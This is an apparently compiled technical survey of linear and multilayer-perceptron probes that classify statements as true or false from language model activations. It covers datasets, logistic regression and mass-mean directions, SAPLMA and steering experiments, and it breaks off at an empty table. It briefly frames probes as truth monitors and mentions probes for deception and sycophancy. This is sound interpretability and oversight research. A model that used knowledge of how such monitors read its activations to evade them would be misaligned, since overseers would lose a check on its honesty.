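# Linear and multilayer perceptron probes for the truth of statements in language model activations

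## How a probe reads truth from a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. In a language model, the activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each piece of a text, and a truth probe uses them to classify a statement as true or false. Most truth probes are linear, meaning that they score an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is itself a small neural network, can separate true from false along curved or bent boundaries that a weighted sum cannot express, so it might find truth information that a linear probe misses.

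This matters for safety because a truth monitor restricted to a linear readout would miss a signal that the model stores nonlinearly. Language models store some other information nonlinearly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 model-task pairings and, in five of them, recovered the answer with an MLP probe after two linear readouts had missed it.

Researchers used probes before applying them to truth. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes on two image-recognition networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier precedent in neuroscience, where researchers apply linear classifiers to brain scans to decode what a brain region represents at a given moment.

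### One statement, step by step

To process the false statement "The city of Zagreb is in Japan.", a model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The full stop is the last token. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and the value of that sum for one token after one layer is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a vector of 4,096 numbers. If the Zagreb sentence has nine tokens, this model computes 288 activations for it, and the researcher has to choose which to use.

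Probes usually read the activation at the final token. In these models, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last one can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave the model a prompt ending in a false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then swapped in, one at a time, activations saved from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Swaps at the end of the statement and at its punctuation shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", which suggests that these activations contain information about the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop to the last word because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

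In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) question the practice of reading truth from the final token. They argue that a model won't necessarily carry the truth signal through to the full stop, and their method searches across the statement's tokens. The objection applies equally to linear and MLP probes, which normally take the same vector as input.

Researchers also choose which layer to read, and they commonly train a separate probe at each of several layers. At any one layer, the Zagreb statement contributes one training example, its activation paired with the label 0 for false. A few hundred or a few thousand other statements supply the rest. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the language model's.

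Probes are tested on statements that were not in their training data. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%, or on a different dataset. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) train on five topics and test on a held-out sixth. This is a harder test than a random split because patterns specific to true sentences about cities, for example, don't help a probe classify sentences about animals.

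### The two kinds of probe

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probe's estimate that the statement is true. The estimate crosses 0.5 where w · h + b equals zero, which is a flat surface cutting activation space in two. The vector w points straight across that surface, and researchers call it a truth direction. Some variants change small things: Poulis and colleagues, for instance, subtract the average activation first and then drop the constant.

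There are several ways to choose w. A logistic regression probe minimises the logistic loss, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so the loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong. A mass-mean probe needs no optimisation, because it sets w to the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones.

An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

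p = σ(v · ReLU(Wh + c) + b)

Here W is a matrix in which each row holds the weights of one hidden unit, c holds the units' constants, and v combines their outputs into a score. The ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, the two weighted sums would reduce to one and the probe would be linear. ReLU makes each hidden unit contribute to the score only for activations on one side of its own flat surface, so the units together can form a boundary with bends. Further hidden layers repeat the weighted sum and ReLU.

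An MLP probe has many more adjustable values than a linear probe. On activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097, while Azaria and Mitchell's MLP classifier, SAPLMA, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, has about 1.09 million. The usual training sets all contain far fewer statements than that, so overfitting is a constant concern.

### Accuracy, AUC and the nonlinear gain

Accuracy is the share of test statements that the probe classifies correctly. A statement is normally classified as "true" if p is above 0.5. When half the statements are true, random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an expected AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation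 gives 1.

A probe can have a high AUC but low accuracy. Suppose it gives two true statements scores of 0.95 and 0.90 and two false ones 0.80 and 0.60. Its AUC is 1, because every true statement scores higher than every false one, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 50%, because it labels all four statements true. Azaria and Mitchell found a smaller gap when they tested their classifier on 245 sentences that a language model, OPT-6.7b, had written itself. On activations from the last layer, the AUC was 0.76 and the accuracy was 62%. The classifier was labeling too many sentences true. When they used 30% of the sentences to set a new threshold, which averaged 0.87, accuracy on the rest was 71%.

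An AUC near 0 means that a probe separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but with the sign reversed. Poulis and colleagues saw this in layers 4 to 10 when they trained linear probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones.

The nonlinear gain is the MLP probe's score minus the linear probe's score, on the same activations and test data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use a design suited to measuring it in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They train a three-layer network on final-token activations, then replace it with a single linear layer and keep the rest of the method. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) makes the same kind of swap on medical statements, using an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units. The "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*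 (2026) is similar but not interchangeable with the nonlinear gain, because its linear score comes from applying the model's own output projection to an intermediate layer, with no training. Part of that gap may therefore be information that a trained linear probe would recover.

A positive gain is hard to interpret because, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) argues, a linear probe recovers only what the activations already encode linearly, while a multilayer probe can compute the target itself. If an MLP probe did better on the Zagreb statement and its neighbours, the model might encode their truth nonlinearly, or the probe might have computed it from other information in the activation, such as the city and country the sentence names. One safeguard is a control task, which trains the same probe on arbitrary labels. *Steerable but Not Decodable* applied such a control to its MLP probes and rejected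 six apparent successes because the probes also scored highly on the control.

An MLP with two hidden ReLU units can reproduce any linear probe, since w · h = ReLU(w · h) − ReLU(−w · h). If an MLP probe still scores lower than a linear probe on test data, the likely reasons are overfitting or imperfect training, and the result provides little evidence about how the model stores truth.

Small differences in accuracy between the two probes may also be due to chance. On a test set of 299 statements, a fifth of Marks and Tegmark's city set, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Testing both probes on the same statements usually reduces the uncertainty in the difference, but a one-point gain on a single split is still weak evidence that one probe is better.

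### The two standard collections

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of statements. Azaria and Mitchell built one of them, the True-False dataset, which has 6,084 statements on six topics: 1,458 on cities, 1,200 on companies, 1,008 on animals, 930 on chemical elements, 876 on inventions and 612 on general scientific facts. For the first five topics, they made statements from tables of properties. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true statement that its atomic number is 1. To make a false statement, they used the value from another row chosen at random, such as 34, and drew again if the two values matched. Scientific facts do not come in tables, so they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the 48 facts that either of them questioned were removed.

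Marks and Tegmark wanted tighter control over wording, so each of their own datasets uses a single template on a single topic. The datasets differ in topic or logical form.

| Set | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." (true) | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Zagreb is not in Japan." (true) | 1,496 |
| Spanish–English translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | 354 |
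| Negated translations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." (true) | 354 |
| Larger than | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four." (true) | 1,980 |
| Conjunctions | Two city statements joined by "both" and "and" | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | Two city statements joined by "either" and "or" | 1,500 |

The datasets are built to rule out several shortcuts a probe could use. Each city has a population above 500,000 and appears in one true and one false statement. Countries in the false statements are sampled as often as they appear in the true ones. Otherwise a probe could score well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so the whole is true half the time. In the disjunctions, the probability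 for each half is 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%, which also makes the whole true half the time.

The negated sets guard against probes that detect plausible wording instead of truth. On the city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. On the negated statements, the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark also made a set of 10,000 nonfactual texts that end in either a likely or an unlikely token. A probe trained on these texts learns likelihood rather than truth, so it is a useful comparison for probes trained on factual statements.

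For less carefully curated statements, they adapted three existing datasets: 1,200 of the True-False statements about companies, 4,450 general claims written by GPT-3, and 31,960 statements from Counterfact, a collection for testing factual recall. Some of the general claims are ambiguous, such as the claim that tomatoes are not actually a vegetable, which is labeled "true".

### What the label records

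Statements like that one show why both groups used mostly simple sentences. If a probe fails on an obscure or disputed claim, nobody can tell whether the model lacks the fact, the sentence has no clear truth value, or the probe is poor. With "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", the first two explanations are unlikely. But easy statements leave little room for a nonlinear probe to improve on a linear one. On the original True-False statements, Haller and colleagues report an AUC of at least 0.96 for both probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the gain cannot exceed 0.04.

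Even for simple sentences, the label records whether a statement is true, not whether the model knows it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A person can check a map and label it false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for treating it as either true or false. The probe still learns from the human label, so a low score on such statements can reflect what the model never learned, what the probe failed to extract, or both. Missing knowledge limits linear and multilayer perceptron probes alike because they use the same activations, so low scores from both are not evidence of a hidden nonlinear signal.

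## Linear truth directions from logistic regression and class means

An MLP's accuracy gain over a linear probe depends as much on the linear probe as on the MLP. Two linear probes trained on the same activations can differ in accuracy by more than ten percentage points, so an MLP that beats the weaker one may only match the stronger. Most studies of truth directions use logistic regression, the difference between class means, or both.

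### The logistic loss

Take N labelled statements, with y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one. Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

where pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b) is the probe's estimate for statement i. A true statement adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it 0.9, 0.69 if the probe gives it 0.5, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1.

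This loss alone does not determine a good probe. Eighty per cent of the city set is about 1,197 statements, while one activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Unless the points are specially arranged, a flat surface can separate 1,197 points in 4,096 dimensions however they are labelled. The probe then reaches 100% accuracy on its training data, and making w longer lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. Marks and Tegmark point out that the direction of w meanwhile converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the flat surface that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

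The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains the same kind of probe to recognise grammatical sentences. It adds α‖w‖² to the loss and tunes α on separate sentences. Poulis and colleagues use a weight decay of 0.1, which has a similar effect, and stop training after 1,000 steps. Whether an MLP seems to help can depend on the strength of the penalty.

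### The difference between class means

The mass-mean direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class means for true and false statements. With the threshold halfway between the means, at m = (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2, the probe classifies a statement as true when θ · (h − m) is positive.

This rule ignores how the activations spread around their means. Suppose they vary widely with the length of the sentence, and the length direction is not at right angles to θ. Part of that variation then enters the score and pushes some true statements below the threshold. The covariance-corrected form allows for this:

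w = Σ⁻¹θ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each one's class mean. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class and more weight to directions in which they vary little. Marks and Tegmark describe this equivalently as stretching and squeezing the space until the variation within classes is equal in every direction, then taking the plain difference of means there. The method is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. If the variation is already equal in every direction, the plain and corrected probes are the same.

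Marks and Tegmark recommend the correction only for test statements from the same distribution as the training statements. A different dataset may have noise of a different shape, so a correction fitted to the training statements can be wrong for it.

Σ is also hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimate may have no inverse if there are fewer statements than dimensions. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) notes this problem when deriving its own corrected direction. A common solution is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible and less sensitive to chance patterns in the sample.

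### Why the corrected form agrees with logistic regression

Assume that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, that both classes have the same covariance Σ, and that true and false statements are equally common. The log odds that a statement is true, given its activation h, are then

−½ (h − μ⁺)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ⁺) + ½ (h − μ⁻)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ⁻)

Multiplying this out produces a term hᵀΣ⁻¹h from each half, with opposite signs. They cancel because both classes have the same Σ, and what remains is

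θᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)

The true probability is therefore σ(w · h + b), with w = Σ⁻¹θ and b = −w · m. Logistic regression fits a function of this form, and its expected loss is lowest when the probe's estimate equals the true probability. With unlimited data, logistic regression would therefore find the corrected mass-mean direction. Marks and Tegmark prove the same result using the rescaling described above. On a finite sample, the two methods usually give somewhat different directions. If true statements are more common than false ones, only the constant b changes.

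The most accurate classifier picks the more probable label. Under the derivation's assumptions, its decision boundary is the hyperplane θᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) = 0, so no other probe, including an MLP, can do better on average than a linear probe with this boundary. If the two covariances differed, the squared terms would not cancel and the best boundary would usually be curved.

### A two-dimensional example

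Let the true statements have mean (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so that θ = (2, 0). In both classes the noise has variance 0.25 in every direction, plus an extra variance of 4 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The extra noise might come from a feature unrelated to truth, such as sentence length. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (1.69, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.81).

The plain mass-mean probe uses only the first coordinate. Each class mean is 1 unit from the threshold, and the noise in that coordinate has a standard deviation of √1.69 = 1.3. The probe errs only when the noise pushes a statement across the threshold, so with Gaussian noise it classifies 78% of statements correctly.

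The corrected direction Σ⁻¹θ is proportional to (2.81, −1.92). With these weights, each class mean is 2.81 from the threshold, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.73. The distance is therefore 1.63 standard deviations instead of 0.77, and the accuracy is 95%.

| Probe | Weights (up to scale) | Distance from mean to threshold | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mass-mean | (1, 0) | 0.77 standard deviations | 78% | 0.86 |
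| Corrected mass-mean | (2.81, −1.92) | 1.63 standard deviations | 95% | 0.99 |

The second coordinate has the same average for true and false statements, but it shares most of its noise with the first, and the negative weight lets the probe subtract that noise. Suppose noise moves a true statement 2 units backwards along (0.6, 0.8), from (1, 0) to (−0.2, −1.6). The first coordinate is now −0.2, so the plain probe classifies the statement as false. The corrected probe computes 2.81 × (−0.2) − 1.92 × (−1.6) = 2.51 and correctly classifies it as true.

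Suppose an MLP trained on these data reaches 95%. This is no better than the corrected probe or a well-fitted logistic regression, because the best possible classifier for these data is linear. A researcher who compared the MLP only with the plain mass-mean probe would see a 17-point gain and might mistake it for strong evidence that the language model stores truth nonlinearly.

The example also shows why the best classifier may not reveal the direction in which truth varies. The direction from the average false statement to the average true one is (1, 0), but the corrected probe's weights point about 34 degrees away from it. Marks and Tegmark criticize logistic regression for this, since it tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features. The tilt helps classification, but it may be unhelpful to someone who wants to change what the model treats as true.

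### The same effect in real activations

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) ran most of the relevant probes on the same activations in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They used three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets that pair factual answers to questions or dialogue replies with hallucinated ones, meaning false or unsupported. The results therefore apply to bare factual statements only by analogy. The probes use the last token's activations, and the AUCs are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

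| Probe | Kind | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of means | Linear | 0.834 |
| SAPLMA | MLP | 0.919 |
| Corrected difference of means, with shrinkage | Linear | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | Linear | 0.952 |
| MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units | MLP | 0.952 |

SAPLMA scores 0.085 higher than the plain difference of means, about the same as the corrected version, and 0.033 lower than penalised logistic regression. The smaller MLP ties with logistic regression, and the two differ by at most 0.002 in all nine combinations. A study that compared either MLP only with the plain difference of means would have found a sizeable gain from nonlinearity.

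Changing only the penalty in logistic regression can change whether it scores higher than an MLP. In a further test on instruction-tuned models, an MLP reading the best layer had a mean AUC of 0.950. On the same activations, logistic regression scored 0.935 with a weak penalty and 0.957 with one a thousand times stronger.

Correcting for covariance can also make a probe worse. When Lee and colleagues rescaled the activations to equalise the noise before fitting logistic regression, the AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. They attribute the drop to directions with very little variance, which the rescaling amplifies along with their sampling noise. They also found that the activations were not exactly Gaussian in any of the nine combinations, so the corrected form and logistic regression can agree only approximately there.

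Discarding most of the dimensions first can also improve the plain difference of means. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied correct and incorrect answers to questions in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The raw difference of means reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.91. They then projected the activations onto a few directions chosen for their covariance with the label, and classified each answer by which class mean was closer. With two to eight dimensions, this came within 0.02 of a trained linear probe. Several nonlinear classifiers, including nearest neighbours and a kernel support vector machine, also stayed within 0.02 of the linear probe on nine models. This is some evidence against a useful nonlinear signal, but the nonlinear classifiers used the projected activations, and the projection selected directions by a linear criterion, so it could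 have removed a signal stored nonlinearly in other directions.

Whether logistic regression or a mass-mean probe performs better can depend on whether the test tasks are represented in the training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained both kinds of probe on a collection of more than 40 datasets. They used the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than the residual stream. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, when the training data included examples from each test dataset, logistic regression averaged 79.1% and the plain mass-mean probe 71.6%. When the test tasks were entirely new, logistic regression averaged 69.2% and mass-mean 70.5%. On Mistral-7B, mass-mean led on new tasks by 77.1% to 72.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that mass-mean is less likely to overfit because it has no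 optimisation step. An MLP probe tested on new tasks should therefore be compared with both linear probes.

### Marks and Tegmark's evidence for a truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* has two versions with different experiments. The December 2023 version studies LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B. The version for COLM 2024, a conference on language modelling, covers LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also examines different layers and reports different figures.

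In the December 2023 version, Marks and Tegmark read the activation at the full stop in layer 13 of LLaMA-13B and layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. They chose these layers with swapping experiments like the one with Toronto and Chicago. In LLaMA-13B, from layer 7 through layer 13, activations at the end of the statement affected the model's answer.

They began with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Although the method never sees the labels, true and false statements mostly formed separate groups when they plotted their simple datasets along the top two components. Each dataset had only one template, so truth was one of the few things that could vary, which made it more likely to appear near the top. But for statements that one number is larger than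 another, the top component seemed to track the size of the difference between the numbers instead. The truth directions for different datasets did not always line up, and those for statements and their negations could be at right angles.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked whether probes could create such a separation by themselves. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes on statements about animals. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.50 and the mass-mean probe 0.58. With the model's real weights, both reached 1.0, so the model learned the separation in training.

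Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason why language models learn to represent truth linearly in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so knowing whether earlier statements were true helps to predict later ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later came to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. They found a similar pattern in pretrained models, but the toy experiment shows only that a linear encoding can arise this way, and large models may acquire theirs differently.

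A separation within one dataset could reflect something specific to that dataset. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on the number comparisons and tested them on the Spanish–English translations, where accuracy was at least 92% in the December 2023 version of the paper. The two datasets differ in topic and template, so a quirk of wording can't easily explain the result. Probes trained on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings did not classify true and false statements accurately, which is evidence against likelihood alone as the explanation. However, the 92% measures the direction more than a finished classifier. Marks and Tegmark centred the activations by subtracting their mean and used probes without a constant b, because many of their training sets did not determine the best constant. Someone monitoring individual statements would also need a threshold that carries over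 to new topics.

Probes transfer much less well between other datasets. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and accuracy fell from 82.3% on that dataset to an average of 54.4% on eight others. Cho and colleagues found AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 when they trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on another. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Lee and colleagues found that mean-difference directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.12, whereas directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a cosine of 0.85. The success with number comparisons comes from short, unambiguous sentences, and it does not establish one direction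 for truth in all kinds of text.

### Changing the model's answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect what the model does. They gave LLaMA-13B a prompt with several translation statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by an unlabelled one. If the unlabelled statement was false, they added a truth vector to the model's activations at the end of the statement in layers 7 to 13, and if it was true, they subtracted the vector. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe output as the average activation for true statements.

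They scored the result with the normalised indirect effect. A value of 0 means the model's answers did not change, and 1 means it called false statements true as confidently as it normally does for true statements, or the reverse. Values can exceed 1.

| Training set and method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.72 | 1.28 |
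| Cities and negated cities, logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated cities, mass-mean | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The mass-mean directions consistently had larger effects than the logistic regression directions, even though they came from statements about cities and were tested on translations. With the strongest one, the model went from giving "TRUE" an average probability of 77% to giving "FALSE" an average probability of 92%. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, had effects between those of the other two methods when trained on statements about cities and their negations.

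The last row weakens the case that these vectors are pure truth directions. A mass-mean vector from nonfactual text had a bigger effect than the logistic regression vector trained on true and false city statements. Marks and Tegmark conclude that likelihood has a much smaller effect than truth. This fits the logistic regression results well but the mass-mean results less well, especially in the false-to-true direction.

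Class means do not always change behaviour better than logistic regression. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in October 2026. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the property better and the difference of means steered the model better. The reverse was true for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim.

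### What removing the top components leaves untested

To measure how much truth information lies outside the top principal components, Marks and Tegmark also removed the first few components and trained logistic regression on a block of the following ones. For comparison, they trained the same probe on random projections with the same number of dimensions. They found that almost no linearly readable information about truth remained after the top few components were removed.

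Marks and Tegmark did not try an MLP on the remaining components, so the result is little evidence about whether those components hold nonlinear information. If the class means are equal, a linear probe gives true and false statements the same average score for every choice of w. Spreading the scores around that average only raises the expected logistic loss, so the best probe sets w to zero and guesses. Removing the components that contain the mean difference is therefore enough to reduce logistic regression to chance, whatever the other components hold. For instance, if the remaining activations of true statements lay close to a central point and those of false ones lay in a ring around it, a linear probe would be at chance while an MLP could separate them perfectly.

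Lee and colleagues' version of this experiment has the same limitation. When they removed only the mean-difference direction, the AUC of logistic regression fell to 0.499. By the same argument, this result is expected whether or not the remaining dimensions contain a nonlinear signal. Their better evidence against such a signal is that logistic regression and the MLP performed equally well on the full activations.

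Researchers who try to erase information from activations face the same gap. *MANCE* (2026) distinguishes erasure methods that target linearly decodable information from those that also remove nonlinear information, such as IGBP and Obliviator. Even if an MLP does no better than chance after erasure, this does not prove that all the information is gone. In one test in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), MLPs with two hidden layers performed at chance on altered activations, while a kernel support vector machine, a different nonlinear classifier, was about 80% accurate. After a further transformation of the same activations, the MLPs did about as well as the support vector machine. The information was therefore present before the transformation, but in a form that the MLPs had difficulty learning.

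## The MLP truth classifier of Azaria and Mitchell

Azaria and Mitchell released the first version of their paper in April 2023, before most of the research on linear truth directions. Their classifier, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is an MLP, and several later studies use it as their nonlinear truth probe. It can classify statements on topics absent from its training data, in some cases with about 90% accuracy. But Azaria and Mitchell did not compare it with a linear probe, so these results are not evidence that a truth probe needs hidden layers.

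### The network and its training

SAPLMA takes one activation of 4,096 numbers and passes it through three hidden layers of ReLU units to a sigmoid output. Each unit has one weight per input and one constant, which gives roughly 1.09 million parameters.

| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, 256 units | 256 × (4,096 + 1) | 1,048,832 |
| Second hidden layer, 128 units | 128 × (256 + 1) | 32,896 |
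| Third hidden layer, 64 units | 64 × (128 + 1) | 8,256 |
| Output | 64 + 1 | 65 |
| Total | | 1,090,049 |

The first hidden layer contains about 96% of the parameters. Each of its 256 units has 4,097 parameters, as many as an entire linear probe.

Azaria and Mitchell train SAPLMA on five of their six topics, which gives between 4,626 training statements (when they hold out cities) and 5,472 (when they hold out scientific facts). SAPLMA therefore has at least 199 parameters per training statement, while a linear probe has fewer than one. Azaria and Mitchell train for five passes through the data with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. They did not tune any of these settings.

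To check for overfitting, Azaria and Mitchell randomly shuffled the true and false labels and trained the classifier again. Using activations from layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, the classifier reached 86.4% training accuracy with the real labels and 62.5% with the shuffled ones. They conclude that the classifier lacks the capacity to overfit the training data completely.

That conclusion is probably wrong. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that even a linear probe can normally fit shuffled labels on 5,000 activations of this size, so SAPLMA could in principle memorise them too. It more likely failed to do so because five passes were too few. The test shows that the real labels are much easier to learn than arbitrary ones, so the activations must have some regular relationship to truth. This relationship could be linear, since a linear probe might well show the same gap.

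### Accuracy on held-out topics

Azaria and Mitchell tested two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, each with 32 layers. For each layer and held-out topic, they trained the classifier three times from different random starting weights and averaged the accuracies. The table gives the mean over the six topics.

| Layer | OPT-6.7b | Llama 2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
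| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| 32 (last) | 64.5% | 71.1% |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are for each model's best layer, selected on the same test topics used to measure accuracy. Choosing the last layer of OPT-6.7b in advance would have given 64%. In Llama 2-7b, the best layer is the earliest one tested, so an even earlier layer might do better.

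Accuracy also varies a lot between topics. The next table shows SAPLMA at the best layer of each model, together with three baselines.

| Held-out topic | SAPLMA, Llama 2-7b | SAPLMA, OPT-6.7b | Same network on BERT | OPT-6.7b, three examples | OPT-6.7b, "It is true that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92.2% | 81.3% | 53.6% | 54.1% | 52.3% |
| Inventions | 89.4% | 72.7% | 55.4% | 48.0% | 50.7% |
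| Chemical elements | 69.4% | 62.0% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Animals | 77.7% | 60.6% | 52.3% | 56.5% | 48.5% |
| Companies | 86.6% | 81.2% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 68.8% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 68.2% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 58.4% |
| Average | 83.0% | 71.0% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 55.9% |

For the first baseline, Azaria and Mitchell trained a network with SAPLMA's architecture on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model. The other two use OPT-6.7b's output probabilities. In the second baseline, the prompt contains three labelled statements from the topic under test, followed by the statement to classify. OPT-6.7b tended to give the word "true" too high a probability, so they divided the probability of "true" by that of "false" and labelled a statement true if the ratio was above average. Using five examples instead of three made almost no difference. In the last baseline, they compared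 the probability of the statement's words after "It is true that" with their probability after "It is false that". They did not run any of these baselines with Llama 2-7b.

Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that their classifier scores well on statements about cities and companies because the models' training data contains more about these topics than about chemical elements and less common animals, but they did not test this.

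### The missing linear probe

The BERT baseline uses the same classifier on BERT's activations. SAPLMA's 17-point lead on OPT-6.7b therefore shows that the classifier can predict truth more accurately from OPT-6.7b's activations than from BERT's. The prompting baselines show that it also extracts more information about truth than OPT-6.7b's answers to prompts contain. Measuring how much the classifier's nonlinearity helps would require comparing it with a linear classifier on the same activations.

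The rest of the paper doesn't compare SAPLMA with a linear probe either. In the test on sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself, the baselines are again BERT and prompting. The discussion compares SAPLMA's scores with the probabilities that the language model assigns to a short list of sentences. Azaria and Mitchell did not vary the number or width of the hidden layers. They come closest to a linear comparison when they mention contrast-consistent search, which often uses a linear probe. They write that it gains only about 4% over asking the model directly, while SAPLMA gains nearly 20%. But these gains come from different models and data, so they don't isolate the effect of the hidden layers.

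The paper shows that a classifier can decode truth from activations and, to some extent, do so on new topics. Azaria and Mitchell describe their network as simple and relatively shallow, and they do not claim that the task requires an MLP. Haller and colleagues later compared SAPLMA's network with a linear version, and both did very well on these statements.

### Negated statements

The True-False dataset contains few negations. Azaria and Mitchell's short list of extra sentences includes two, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". SAPLMA correctly gives these false sentences low scores (0.03 and 0.08), but so would a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score.

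Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt SAPLMA for LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. They used the activations of the token before the full stop at layers 52, 56 and 60, and added 10,000 statements about capital cities to the training data. For each topic and layer they kept the best of ten classifiers, which gives higher scores than averaging would. On affirmative statements about the six original topics, accuracy ranged from 69% to 88%.

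They then negated statements from two of the topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the resulting statements were true. For the first test, they trained the classifiers only on the original, mostly affirmative statements about other topics. For the second, they also trained them on the affirmative statements from the tested topic and the negated statements from the other of the two topics.

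| | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
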